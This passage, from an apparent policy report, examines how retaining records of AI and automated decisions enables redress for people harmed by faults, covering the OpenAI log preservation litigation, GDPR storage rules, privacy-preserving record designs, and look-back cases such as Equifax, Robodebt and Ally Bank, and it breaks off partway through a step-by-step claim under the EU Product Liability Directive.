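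Police use chats too. OpenAI told the FBI about a user in Florida who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty to charges over threats he had sent her. Many people would welcome that disclosure. Police requests for user data are still rare but growing. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

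A company may also find new uses for data it kept for a good reason. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertising. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A lender that kept files for redress might want to train its next model on them.

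People may also hold back when they know someone is keeping a record. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US government. The evidence for chatbots is weaker. More than a billion people a week use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, so the long public dispute over its logs has not driven most users away, but a count of users can't show whether they have stopped asking about their health or their debts.

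### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

That dispute began as a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers later joined it. They argue that the companies built their AI on millions of news articles and now compete unfairly with the outlets that wrote them (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). To support their claim, the publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs, which could show how often it had repeated their articles but also contained its users' private conversations.

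When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. OpenAI replied that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their work. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve from then on all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of other conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Three days later, Wang (2025), in *Order*, rejected this argument for the time being. She gave the example of a user who had found a way to read paywalled articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence. If such users delete more than others, the remaining chats will make copying look rarer than it was. The same problem could affect redress, because someone who followed a chatbot's bad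 advice might delete the chat out of embarrassment.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, and it did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" contract, because OpenAI never stored their data. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the software developer Willison called the order "very worrying" and pointed out that it included supposedly temporary chats.

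OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed. Selecting accounts this way is a much narrower way to preserve evidence, but it works only if claimants already know whose logs they need. OpenAI says that the saved chats date from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team can open them, and that it is not giving them to anyone for now.

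The publishers separately asked for a sample of the chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They wanted 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over all 20 million. Wang ordered it to do so, and in November 2025 it asked her to reconsider. The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, responded that OpenAI's concern for privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Later that month OpenAI (2025) appealed to a more senior judge, arguing that at most 0.006% of the conversations (1,200 of the 20 million) could support the claim that ChatGPT recites articles word for word. That is a far smaller share than the lender's 4,500 out of 120,000.

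On 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein sided with the publishers and upheld Wang's decision. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order limiting who could see the data. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications", according to the National Law Review. That reasoning would be less convincing for a loan applicant, who can't get a loan without handing over their data, and it wouldn't apply to Rite Aid's shoppers, who didn't know that cameras were scanning them.

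Wang had been more protective of the Times's own logs. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes how she refused to make the newspaper hand over records of its staff's use of AI. She found that the records were not relevant to the main issue, and checking more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal material would have taken over 1,300 hours and cost over $1 million.

Removing identifying details from the 20 million chats proved difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered them with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang said this had made the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She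 also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness on these subjects, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

The publishers questioned that witness again in April, and on 9 July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that:

- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them.
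- It continued deleting after the order of May 2025, and had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample as a result. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.
- It told the court that it couldn't search its logs for the publishers' articles, when it already had the tools and a collection of 78 million de-identified conversations.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's outputs systematically copied their work, and to make OpenAI pay their legal fees for this part of the case. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026)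 reports that OpenAI described its conduct as routine for such a heavily fought lawsuit. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion yet. Stein gave the publishers until 25 November 2026 to request a decision without trial on ChatGPT's outputs, with any final reply due on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

If the publishers are right about the search tools, OpenAI could have protected both sides much better. It keeps logs searchable for 30 days, so it could have searched each month's chats for the publishers' articles, kept the matches and deleted the rest on schedule. Other companies could do the same once they know what a fault looks like. The lender couldn't have done this during its six-month fault because nobody knew yet what to search for.

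### What EU data protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (the minimisation rule). It also forbids keeping the data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires (the storage limitation rule), but it sets no fixed number of years. "It might be useful one day" is too vague a purpose, but "finding and compensating applicants if we discover a fault in the credit model" is probably specific enough.

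The lender also needs a legal ground for keeping the data. Once the AI Act's six-month minimum applies, it will provide one for the first six months. After that, the lender would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing its own interests, or those of other people such as wrongly refused applicants, against the interests of everyone in the records.

The GDPR makes several exceptions for legal claims. A person can normally have their data erased when the company no longer needs it, but not if someone needs the data to bring or defend a claim. A similar exception applies to sensitive data, such as health records. People who need their data for a claim can also ask a company to freeze it instead of deleting it. The company may then store the data but can do little else with it without their consent. However, an applicant who doesn't know about a fault in the AI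 system has no reason to ask.

It is less clear how likely a claim has to be before a company may keep data on everyone. The UK has almost the same rules, and its regulator accepts in its guidance that a company may need records to defend possible future claims, but says it should delete anything that couldn't be relevant, and the rest once a claim can no longer arise. France's regulator, the CNIL, describes an "intermediate archive", which only a few staff can open, for data that a company no longer uses day to day but may need in a dispute. Both approaches suggest that the lender could keep files until the limitation period ends if it restricted access to them.

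The EU's highest court has been stricter in two related cases. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data about practically everyone's communications for six months to two years, partly because the directive covered people with no link to serious crime. In 2023 it ruled that German credit agencies couldn't keep records of discharged debts after the public insolvency register had deleted them. Both cases differ from a company locking records away for the benefit of the people in them, because the telecoms data was for the police and the credit agencies used theirs to score people.

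### Is possible redress a good enough reason?

The argument for keeping everyone's records is that anyone might turn out to be a victim. Neither the lender nor the applicant knows at the time whether a decision is faulty, so the record works a little like insurance. Deleting the evidence may save the lender 9 million euros at its customers' expense. A privacy rule that requires early deletion can therefore shield a company from compensation claims by the people the rule is meant to protect.

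Opponents would reply that most models may never develop such a fault, and that storage limitation exists to stop companies from keeping data just in case. Most people whose data leaks are also not among those compensated. A company could use redress as an excuse to keep data it wants for marketing or training, just as it could cite privacy to justify destroying evidence.

Security and good design can change whether records are worth keeping, as a rough calculation shows. The lender's victims lost 9 million euros, or 75 euros for each of the 120,000 applicants. If there is a 5% chance of a similar fault that could be put right only with the records, keeping them is worth 3.75 euros to the average applicant. If there is also a 5% chance that the records leak, keeping them is worthwhile only if a leak would cost the average applicant less than 75 euros. Cutting the chance of a leak to 1% raises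 that limit to 375 euros. The percentages are guesses, and some people would suffer far more than the average from a leak, such as someone hiding their new address from a violent partner.

The case for keeping records until claims expire seems fairly strong for decisions about credit, jobs and benefits. One wrong decision can cost thousands of euros, and a decision record contains a limited set of facts, most of which the person supplied for that decision. The case is much weaker for general chatbots, because a chat can include anything from a medical diagnosis to a confession, often about people who never used the chatbot, and most chats lead to no decision about anyone.

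### Why anonymous records can't find anyone

Companies could avoid much of this conflict by keeping only anonymous data, to which the GDPR doesn't apply. Anonymous data can be good evidence that a fault did harm. Suppose the lender kept only monthly totals, which showed that it refused 30% of applicants while the faulty version was running and 26.25% in other months. If the applicants were otherwise similar, the difference of 3.75 percentage points correctly gives 4,500 extra refusals. A regulator could use that figure to set a fine, or a court could use it to set the size of a compensation fund. But nobody could tell which of the 36,000 refusals were the extra ones.

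If the lender kept each applicant's inputs without their name, it could replay every case and identify the 4,500 files the fault had affected, but it would not know whom to pay. Some privacy techniques are designed to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to published statistics so that they would look almost the same if any one person's record were missing.

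The 20 million ChatGPT conversations have the same limits. They can help show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, and the publishers don't need users' names for that because they can recognise their own text. But if the chats showed that ChatGPT had given thousands of people dangerous medical advice, the publishers' copy couldn't be used to warn those people. The sample also leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so even the frequencies may be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole.

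Removing names doesn't reliably make detailed records anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them from what she had searched for. An applicant's salary, rent, employer and postcode could easily identify them in the same way. Removing names can therefore prevent victims from being found while still leaving other people in the records identifiable.

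### Designs that expose fewer people

A better approach is to keep the link to each person but make it hard to use without a good reason. The table shows which of the five questions can still be answered under each of six designs, with anonymous totals for comparison. "In part" appears under losses because most evidence of loss is outside the log in every design.

| Design | Who was exposed? | Which version? | What would have happened? | What did they lose? | How to reach them? |
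|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate custody of names | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, through the custodian |
| Two-party encryption | Yes, once opened | Yes, once opened | Yes, once opened | In part | Yes, once opened |
| Staged deletion, after the inputs are gone | Yes | Yes | Only roughly, from the score | Very little | Yes |
| Destroying keys | Only before destruction | Only before destruction | Only before destruction | In part, before destruction | Only before destruction |
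| User-held copies | Only people who come forward | For those people | For those people | For those people, in part | They contact the company |
| No storage by the provider | Only from customers' records | Only from customers' records | Only from customers' records | Only from customers' records | Only from customers' records |
| Anonymous totals | Only how many | Yes, for the group | Only how many results changed | Only an estimated total | No |

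With separate custody, the lender stores each file under a code, and an independent custodian keeps the list that links codes to names. Lawyers call such a file a pseudonymised record. After a fault, the lender replays all 120,000 files, sends the custodian the codes for the 4,500 affected files, and gets back only those names. A thief would need both the files and the list to be sure of who everyone was. But the files alone can still reveal people's identities, as AOL's searches did, so the lender should remove details the model didn't use, such as the street address. The scheme also fails if the custodian goes out of business or loses the list.

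Encryption can prevent any single organisation from opening a record. A simple method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, hides the key in a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the line starts at 7 and rises by 3 with each step, giving 10, 13 and 16. The lender gets the first point, a regulator the second and a consumer organisation the third. Infinitely many lines pass through any single point, so one holder learns nothing about the key. Any two holders can draw the line and follow it back to 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic. With only two holders, a lender that wanted to avoid paying could keep a record closed by refusing to cooperate, so a third is needed. However, the lender can't examine its own records alone, which makes faults harder to notice. It would need to keep anonymous totals alongside them for monitoring.

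Under staged deletion, a company deletes more of each record as it ages, as in the retention schedule suggested earlier. The lender could add a stage by deleting copies of payslips and credit reports after two years but keeping the values that the model received. It could still replay most decisions, but it could not detect a misread payslip. Once it deletes those values too, it can use the scores only to narrow the search for people who were harmed. Staged deletion is the easiest design to introduce, and the lender may have to do something similar to satisfy the storage limitation rule.

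Deleting records is difficult because tamper-evident logs depend on nobody removing entries, and old backups are hard to edit. Destroying encryption keys avoids both problems. If the lender encrypts each record with a separate key and calculates the log's hashes from the encrypted version, it can destroy the key and leave the entry in place. The hashes still match, but nobody can read the record, even in a backup. A year's keys take up less than 8 megabytes. Separate keys also let the lender preserve one applicant's file without keeping everyone else's. But destroying a key is instant and irreversible, so any order to stop deletion has to cover the keys as well. Outsiders also can't easily check that no copy of a key survives.

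User-held copies remove the need for a central store. The lender could send every applicant a signed copy of their record and then delete its own. Anyone who later heard about the fault could send the copy back for a replay. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants still had their copies and responded, the lender would find 900 of the 4,500. It would probably work better for the lender to delete the names and contact details but keep the inputs under the decision reference printed on the refusal letter. After a replay, it would publish the 4,500 references, and applicants would check them against their letters. The references would mean nothing to anyone else. In both versions, people would still have to come forward themselves, as the victims of Capture had to. Neither version helps someone who never received a copy or letter, such as a woman depicted in a deepfake.

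Under a contract like OpenAI's zero data retention agreement, the provider never stores the inputs or outputs. This protects people well if the provider suffers a leak or receives a court order. In the payslip example, such a contract would hardly hinder redress if the lender kept the payslips, the software's readings and the version name returned with each answer. But if each company relies on another to keep the records, there may be none. Before signing, the lender should check that its own log contains everything the provider won't keep.

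The lender could combine several of these designs. It could encrypt each record with its own key, split the keys between three organisations and give the names to a separate custodian. After the fault was discovered, two of the three organisations would release the keys for the affected six months, and the lender would replay the files on a computer with no internet connection. Only the 4,500 codes would leave that computer, so the custodian would never have to look up the other 115,500 people. Running this system would cost far more than storing the records, so it makes most sense where a single wrong decision can cost someone thousands of euros.

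## Finding the people a fault affected

Once the hypothetical lender knows that its credit model wrongly refused people, it has to identify them through a look-back, a search of past records for everyone a newly discovered fault may have affected. The lender can do most of this by computer because it kept the model's inputs. The Australian government considered a similar search for people with miscalculated welfare debts and concluded that it would take thousands of officials several years.

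### The look-back procedure

A look-back has six steps:

1. Stop deleting any records that might be relevant.
2. Work out when the fault began and ended.
3. List everyone whose case the faulty version handled.
4. Replay their cases, which means running a corrected system on the retained inputs.
5. Sort the results into changed, unchanged and undecidable.
6. Check a sample by hand.

The lender has to stop deletion everywhere, including in its log and backups, and keep its encryption keys and the faulty version of the model. It should also ask its suppliers, such as the credit bureau, to keep their records.

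To find out when the fault began and ended, the lender starts with the dates on which it installed and replaced the faulty version. It then reruns a few hundred decisions from just before and just after that period on a corrected system. If any of them come out differently, the fault may have lasted longer than the lender thought. Equifax made a similar discovery in 2022, while removing duplicate debts that a coding error had added to 46,400 credit files. According to the CFPB, it found another 10,000 duplicates, going back to at least January 2020.

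The lender can list the people exposed by searching its log for the faulty version. The search returns 120,000 applications, including 84,000 approvals. The lender should replay the approvals too, because the fault might have given some borrowers a smaller loan or a higher rate. The search is quick only if the records are easy to query. Equifax kept its records of past disputes over credit files in several systems, and the CFPB has ordered it to set up a way to search and export the records of any group of consumers.

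Before it uses the corrected model, the lender should run the faulty one on the stored inputs. If the results don't match the logged decisions, some of the inputs or settings are probably missing, and the lender can't rely on a replay with the corrected model either. (A language model can fail this test even if the records are complete, because its answers vary from run to run.)

The corrected model should fix the fault and change nothing else. Suppose the lender has since raised its approval threshold from 580 to 600. If it replayed the old applications with the new threshold, it would miss everyone with a corrected score between 580 and 599, who should have got a loan at the time.

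In this example, the replay changes none of the approvals. The 36,000 refusals come out like this:

| Result | After the replay | After reviewers decide the unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to an approval | 4,200 | 4,500 |
| Still a refusal | 31,000 | 31,500 |
| Undecidable | 800 | 0 |

The 800 undecidable applicants have corrected scores between 560 and 579. The lender's rules send such cases to a human reviewer, but these applicants never had a review because the faulty model scored them too low. Reviewers now look at the original files and approve 300 of the applicants. The reviewers should be independent of the lender, because it has to pay for every approval. Real look-backs usually end with some undecidable cases because some files are incomplete.

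Finally, someone checks a random sample of the 31,500 confirmed refusals against the original documents. This can reveal mistakes that the replay repeats, such as a misread payslip. If 300 checks find no wrong refusals, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group, or about 315 people, were wrongly refused. Lowering that limit to about 30 people would take roughly 3,000 checks.

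### Equifax's search

Equifax reviewed its wrong credit scores in 2022. The CFPB found that the fixed-date error came from test code the company had put on a live server. After fixing the code, Equifax simulated what the scores should have been and compared them with those it had calculated during the error, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026).

| Group | Number of people |
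|---|---|
| Score or related data differed at all | About 4 million |
| Score at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 |
| Score at least 25 points too low | 139,000 |
| May have received worse credit terms | "Thousands" |

ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) attributes the first figure to the consumers' lawyers. The other figures come from the CFPB.

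Equifax (2022) said it fixed the problem on 6 April, but the CFPB found that the error lasted until 8 April. If the four million people were spread evenly over the 23 days, the last two days would account for about 350,000 of them.

The settlement covers anyone whose score or data differed "according to the OMS Analysis", which is Equifax's own analysis (OMS is the name of the server). Anyone the analysis missed can't claim a share but doesn't give up the right to sue. People whose scores were too high are also eligible, and they can claim the same share as someone whose score fell by 50 points. The settlement therefore uses the analysis to find people but not to work out how much each of them lost.

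The error lowered about 76,000 people's credit scores in New York alone, but only the lenders could tell who had lost money. Some lenders had also bought the underlying data and fed it into their own models, which Equifax couldn't rerun. By the summer of 2022, Equifax had told lenders and insurers about the error and offered to reimburse them if they compensated their customers. National Mortgage News reports that "dozens" did so.

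It's unclear how many lenders searched their files and found nobody to compensate, and how many didn't search. Equifax's offer covered the cost of compensation, but a lender that had overcharged a customer had little to gain from discovering the error. A regulator could fix this by requiring every lender that received a wrong score to rerun its decision with the correct score and report the result.

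### Robodebt and income apportionment

Two Australian welfare programmes, neither of which used machine learning, show how much a review of past cases depends on what the original records contain. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* explains that Robodebt debts date from July 2015 to November 2019. The agency used averaged income figures from the tax office to claim that people had been overpaid benefits.

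The agency could list these debts from its own records, which also showed who had paid and how much, and it didn't need to recalculate them. In 2019 the government conceded in court that an average was not enough to establish a debt, so people were entitled to a refund of everything they had paid towards these debts. Refunds and notices began in 2020. In 2021 the Federal Court put the total claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from about 433,000 people.

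Income apportionment was an older method and is much harder to correct. Australia reduces people's benefits according to how much they earn in each fortnight. A payslip often covered parts of two benefit fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. From at least the early 1990s until December 2020, officials spread the pay evenly over the period the payslip covered. The law at the time generally didn't allow this.

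Spreading the pay could make a debt either too high or too low. Suppose a full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300. An official finds a payslip the person didn't report. It covers two weeks, one in each of two fortnights, but the person worked in only one of those weeks and had no other income.

| Pay | Debt with the pay spread evenly | Correct debt |
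|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 | A$200 | A$350 |
| A$2,400 | A$900 | A$500 |

In the first case, spreading the pay lets the person use the A$300 allowance twice, which makes the debt too low. In the second, the correct calculation takes away only one fortnight's benefit, while spreading the pay takes away most of the benefit for both fortnights.

To correct a debt, an official needs to know what the person earned each day, and the agency had never recorded that. Keeping the inputs wouldn't have solved the problem, because the input was the payslip, which didn't show daily earnings. Keeping inputs works only if the corrected method uses the same information as the faulty one.

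The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* estimates that income apportionment may have affected about 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion, belonging to about 3 million people. The average debt was 19 years old, and people had fully repaid 97% of them. Half were for A$330 or less.

Services Australia reviewed a sample of 970 debts by hand:

| Result | Debts |
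|---|---|
| Income apportionment not used | 356 |
| Used, and the debt was too high | 272 |
| Used, and the debt was too low | 126 |
| Used, but the amount was right | 11 |
| Used, but too little information to recalculate | 205 |

The method had therefore affected 614 debts, or 63%. Reviewers could not recalculate a third of those. Of the 409 they could recalculate, about a third went up or stayed the same, and the median change was less than A$100. The reviewers didn't contact employers or banks, which might have allowed them to recalculate some of the others. But the sample contained only debts for payments after 2003, and the evidence for older debts is probably worse.

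If the other debts are like the sample, about 3.5 million were affected and about 2.3 million were too high. But nobody can tell which ones without reviewing each debt by hand. Services Australia estimates that a full recalculation takes 7.5 hours for a simple debt and 30 for a complex one. Even if all 3.5 million were simple, this would take about 26 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 15,000 people. Correcting a typical debt would cost more than the amount corrected.

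### The choice the government made

The department compared six options. It estimated how much time and effort each would require from individuals, businesses and community organisations over ten years, but excluded government spending. Senior officials also scored each option for fairness and speed.

| Option | Cost to people and organisations | Officials' score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Not estimated | −3 |
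| Cancel and refund every possibly affected debt | Saves A$18.2 million | −1 |
| Find and recalculate every affected debt | A$1,422 million | −8 |
| Make the old method valid by law | A$2.8 million | +1 |
| Do that, and cancel up to A$200 of each debt on hold | Saves about A$0.8 million | +1 |
| Make the method valid, and compensate people who apply | A$58.7 million | +2 |

Refunding everyone would have avoided the search, and the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, supported cancelling all the affected debts. The department objected that people had already repaid about A$4 billion, much of which they owed. Some debt remained in more than 90% of the cases the department recalculated.

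The objection is reasonable, but the scores only weakly support the government's choice. They weight six groups equally, so inconvenience to employers and banks counts as much as the interests of people with wrong debts. They also came from officials of the government that would have had to pay the refunds.

The government chose the last option. Parliament made the old calculations valid, and people can apply for compensation until 29 January 2027. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out the payments:

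| Size of the debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than A$200 | The full amount |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

Someone with a debt of A$330 gets A$200, probably more than the mistake cost them. Someone whose A$6,000 debt was A$2,000 too high gets only A$600, and to receive it has to give up any further claim over the method. The scheme covers only debts for periods from 20 September 2003 onwards.

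The scheme avoids recalculation, but staff still have to check whether income apportionment affected each debt. The department expected about 900,000 people to apply, with 1.6 million debts between them. If that estimate is right, fewer than a third of the 3 million people whose debts may have been affected will apply.

### Contests for limited places

The lender can approve every applicant who meets its standard, so it can replay each case separately. An employer with five jobs to fill can't replay cases separately, because whether one applicant gets a job depends on everyone else's scores.

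Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and software picks the 50 with the highest scores for an interview. The lowest score on the shortlist is 70. The employer later learns that a fault reduced some applicants' scores. After it corrects them, 60 of the rejected applicants score more than 70. But there are still only 50 places, so the corrected scores raise the cutoff to 76, which only 20 of the 60 reach. If the employer had replayed the cases one at a time against the old cutoff of 70, it would have wrongly told the other 40 that they had missed an interview because of the fault.

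The employer therefore needs the records of every applicant, including those the fault didn't affect. If it deleted a tenth of the files, it might not be able to tell whether an applicant with a corrected score of 76 would have made the shortlist, even if that applicant's own file were complete.

A replay also can't show which of the 20 would have got a job, because nobody interviewed them. If they were as good as the other people on the shortlist, each had a one in ten chance, so the group probably lost about two jobs, but no record can show who would have got them. Similarly, iTutorGroup's software rejected more than 200 people because of their age. Removing the age rule shows that they should have stayed under consideration, but not that the company would have hired any particular one of them.

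### Discrimination when nobody recorded race

In discrimination cases, the records often lack the characteristic that led to the unfair treatment. Ally, a US bank, let car dealers add to the interest rate on loans arranged through them, and paid them from the extra. In 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice concluded that Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid more than similar white borrowers, and ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages. Dealers set these markups, but a pricing model could cause the same problem.

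The agencies estimated that about 235,000 borrowers had overpaid, but had no list of those borrowers. Car lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race, as the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains. The CFPB instead estimated each borrower's race from their surname and address.

Suppose 40% of people with the borrower's surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in the borrower's neighbourhood. The method multiplies 40 by three to get 120 and compares this with 60, which gives a two-in-three chance that the borrower is Black. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that the method treats surname and address as independent, which can bias the results. Voter records that show names and places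 together can reduce this problem.

The method can miss a lot of people. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015), citing internal CFPB memoranda, reported that the method identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants in a dataset where their race was known. Requiring less certainty before counting someone as Black would find more victims but also include more people who aren't eligible.

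The CFPB responded by asking for more confirmation when it was less certain. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives the details. The report is openly hostile to the CFPB and the committee never adopted it, but the report's figures come from a CFPB briefing.

| Estimated chance of belonging to a minority | Letters sent | What the borrower had to do | Response |
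|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 201,212 | Nothing | 0.46% opted out |
| 50% to 95% | 218,457 | Sign and return a form | 47.92% did |
| Below 50% | None | Ask for a form | 94 people claimed |

If the estimates were accurate, at most about 10,000 people in the top group were ineligible. Only about 900 opted out, so several thousand white borrowers may have received money. If the average chance of being eligible in the middle group was 75%, about 164,000 of the people who got a letter were eligible. Only about 105,000 returned the form, so at least 59,000 eligible people would have received nothing. Requiring a form probably excluded many more victims in the middle group than the number of wrong payments it would have prevented in the top group.

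About 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on about 235,000 loans received money, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*. A CFPB official told the committee's staff that this total had "validated" the method because it matched the original estimate. But the match is weak evidence that the method worked, because the CFPB had considered how many payments different cut-offs would produce before it chose them.

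Even a perfect list of borrowers' races would not have shown who had overpaid. The CFPB counted a minority borrower as overcharged if the dealer's markup was above the average for white borrowers. The Republican staff objected that this ignored differences in credit history, loan size and dealer. Their objection was reasonable, and the test could also miss victims. A Black borrower whose markup was slightly below the white average got nothing, even if the dealer would have charged them no markup had they been white.

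The CFPB would be unlikely to bring the same case today. In April 2026 it amended its rules to state that US credit discrimination law does not cover practices that merely have unequal effects (CFPB, *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*).

### Bad advice from a chatbot

A chatbot's log can show who received bad advice, but usually not who followed it. Suppose a lender's chatbot wrongly told customers that they could skip a payment without a fee. The lender can't find them all by searching for one sentence, because the chatbot worded its answer differently each time. The lender could use another language model to find answers with the same meaning, then check a sample of conversations by hand, including some that the model didn't select.

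Say this search finds 3,000 customers, and the lender's payment records show that 400 of them skipped a payment in the following two months and paid a fee. Normally about 5% of customers, or 150 out of 3,000, would do so. The advice therefore probably caused about 250 of the 400 missed payments, but the lender can't tell which ones. Since the fee is small and the lender knows who paid it, the simplest answer is to refund all 400.

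This works because the harm left a trace in the lender's other records. If the chatbot gave wrong advice about tax or medicine, the tax office or a hospital would hold any trace, and the company would have to ask its users what they did. The company would also miss anyone who heard the advice from somebody else.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt. The airline's chatbot had told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline then refused his request. He had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An airline in this position could look for other victims by comparing its chatbot's log with its refused refund requests. It would still miss anyone who bought a full-price ticket because of the chatbot's answer but never asked for a refund because they had since learned the real policy.

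## Getting the records to claimants and courts

Moffatt had a screenshot, but most people harmed by an AI system have no such record, and a company that expects to pay compensation may not want to search its log for them. Claimants then have to get the records from the company themselves. They would normally ask the company first, then complain to a regulator, and sue only if both fail. At any stage, they may need an order to stop the company from deleting the records.

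### Asking the company

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The first copy is free, and the company has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could use this right to get dental records for a claim against the dentist, so claimants can openly request records for this purpose. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make the right less reliable for claimants.

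Suppose the applicant in the invented lender's sample record asks for their data. The reply should include the inputs and the score of 571. It would show that the lender was missing the age of the applicant's oldest account and assumed 24 months, which the applicant may know is wrong. But the applicant wouldn't get the model or anyone else's file, so they couldn't rerun the decision or look for a pattern across applicants.

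If a decision was fully automated, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that had supplied the credit assessment, argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that the company must explain, in terms the customer can understand, which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

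The sample applicant might not qualify for this explanation, because a human reviewer confirmed the refusal. But the reviewer took only 40 seconds, and the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit bureau's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

People can also pool the replies they get. OpenSCHUFA, a German project launched in 2018, asked volunteers to donate their credit reports so that researchers could look for patterns in how the country's main credit bureau scored people. Pooling replies might have exposed a rule like iTutorGroup's age rule, but only if enough of the rejected applicants had suspected a problem and asked for their records. If someone's records don't include their name, they also have to help the company find those records. A shopper wrongly flagged by a system like Rite Aid's would probably have to send the shop a photo.

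### Asking a regulator

A regulator can demand records that no individual could get, including the model and other people's files. For example, the CFPB could count the people whose credit scores Equifax had lowered by at least 25 points, while each consumer could at best have checked their own score.

Complaining to a regulator is free, but the regulator decides how far to investigate and generally doesn't have to pass its evidence on to victims. It can also rule against a company without the claimant getting anything. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its credit assessment of a customer. The body responsible for enforcing the order then decided that the company had already said enough, and the customer had to go back to court.

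### Suing under the new Product Liability Directive

Courts in many European countries have traditionally had little power to make one side give evidence to the other. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will change this for some AI cases. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, expressly covers software, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were careful. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

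Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses tells a user to inject far too much, and the user ends up in hospital. Under Articles 9 and 10, a claim could go like this:

1. The user sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as hospital records and a screenshot of the dose.
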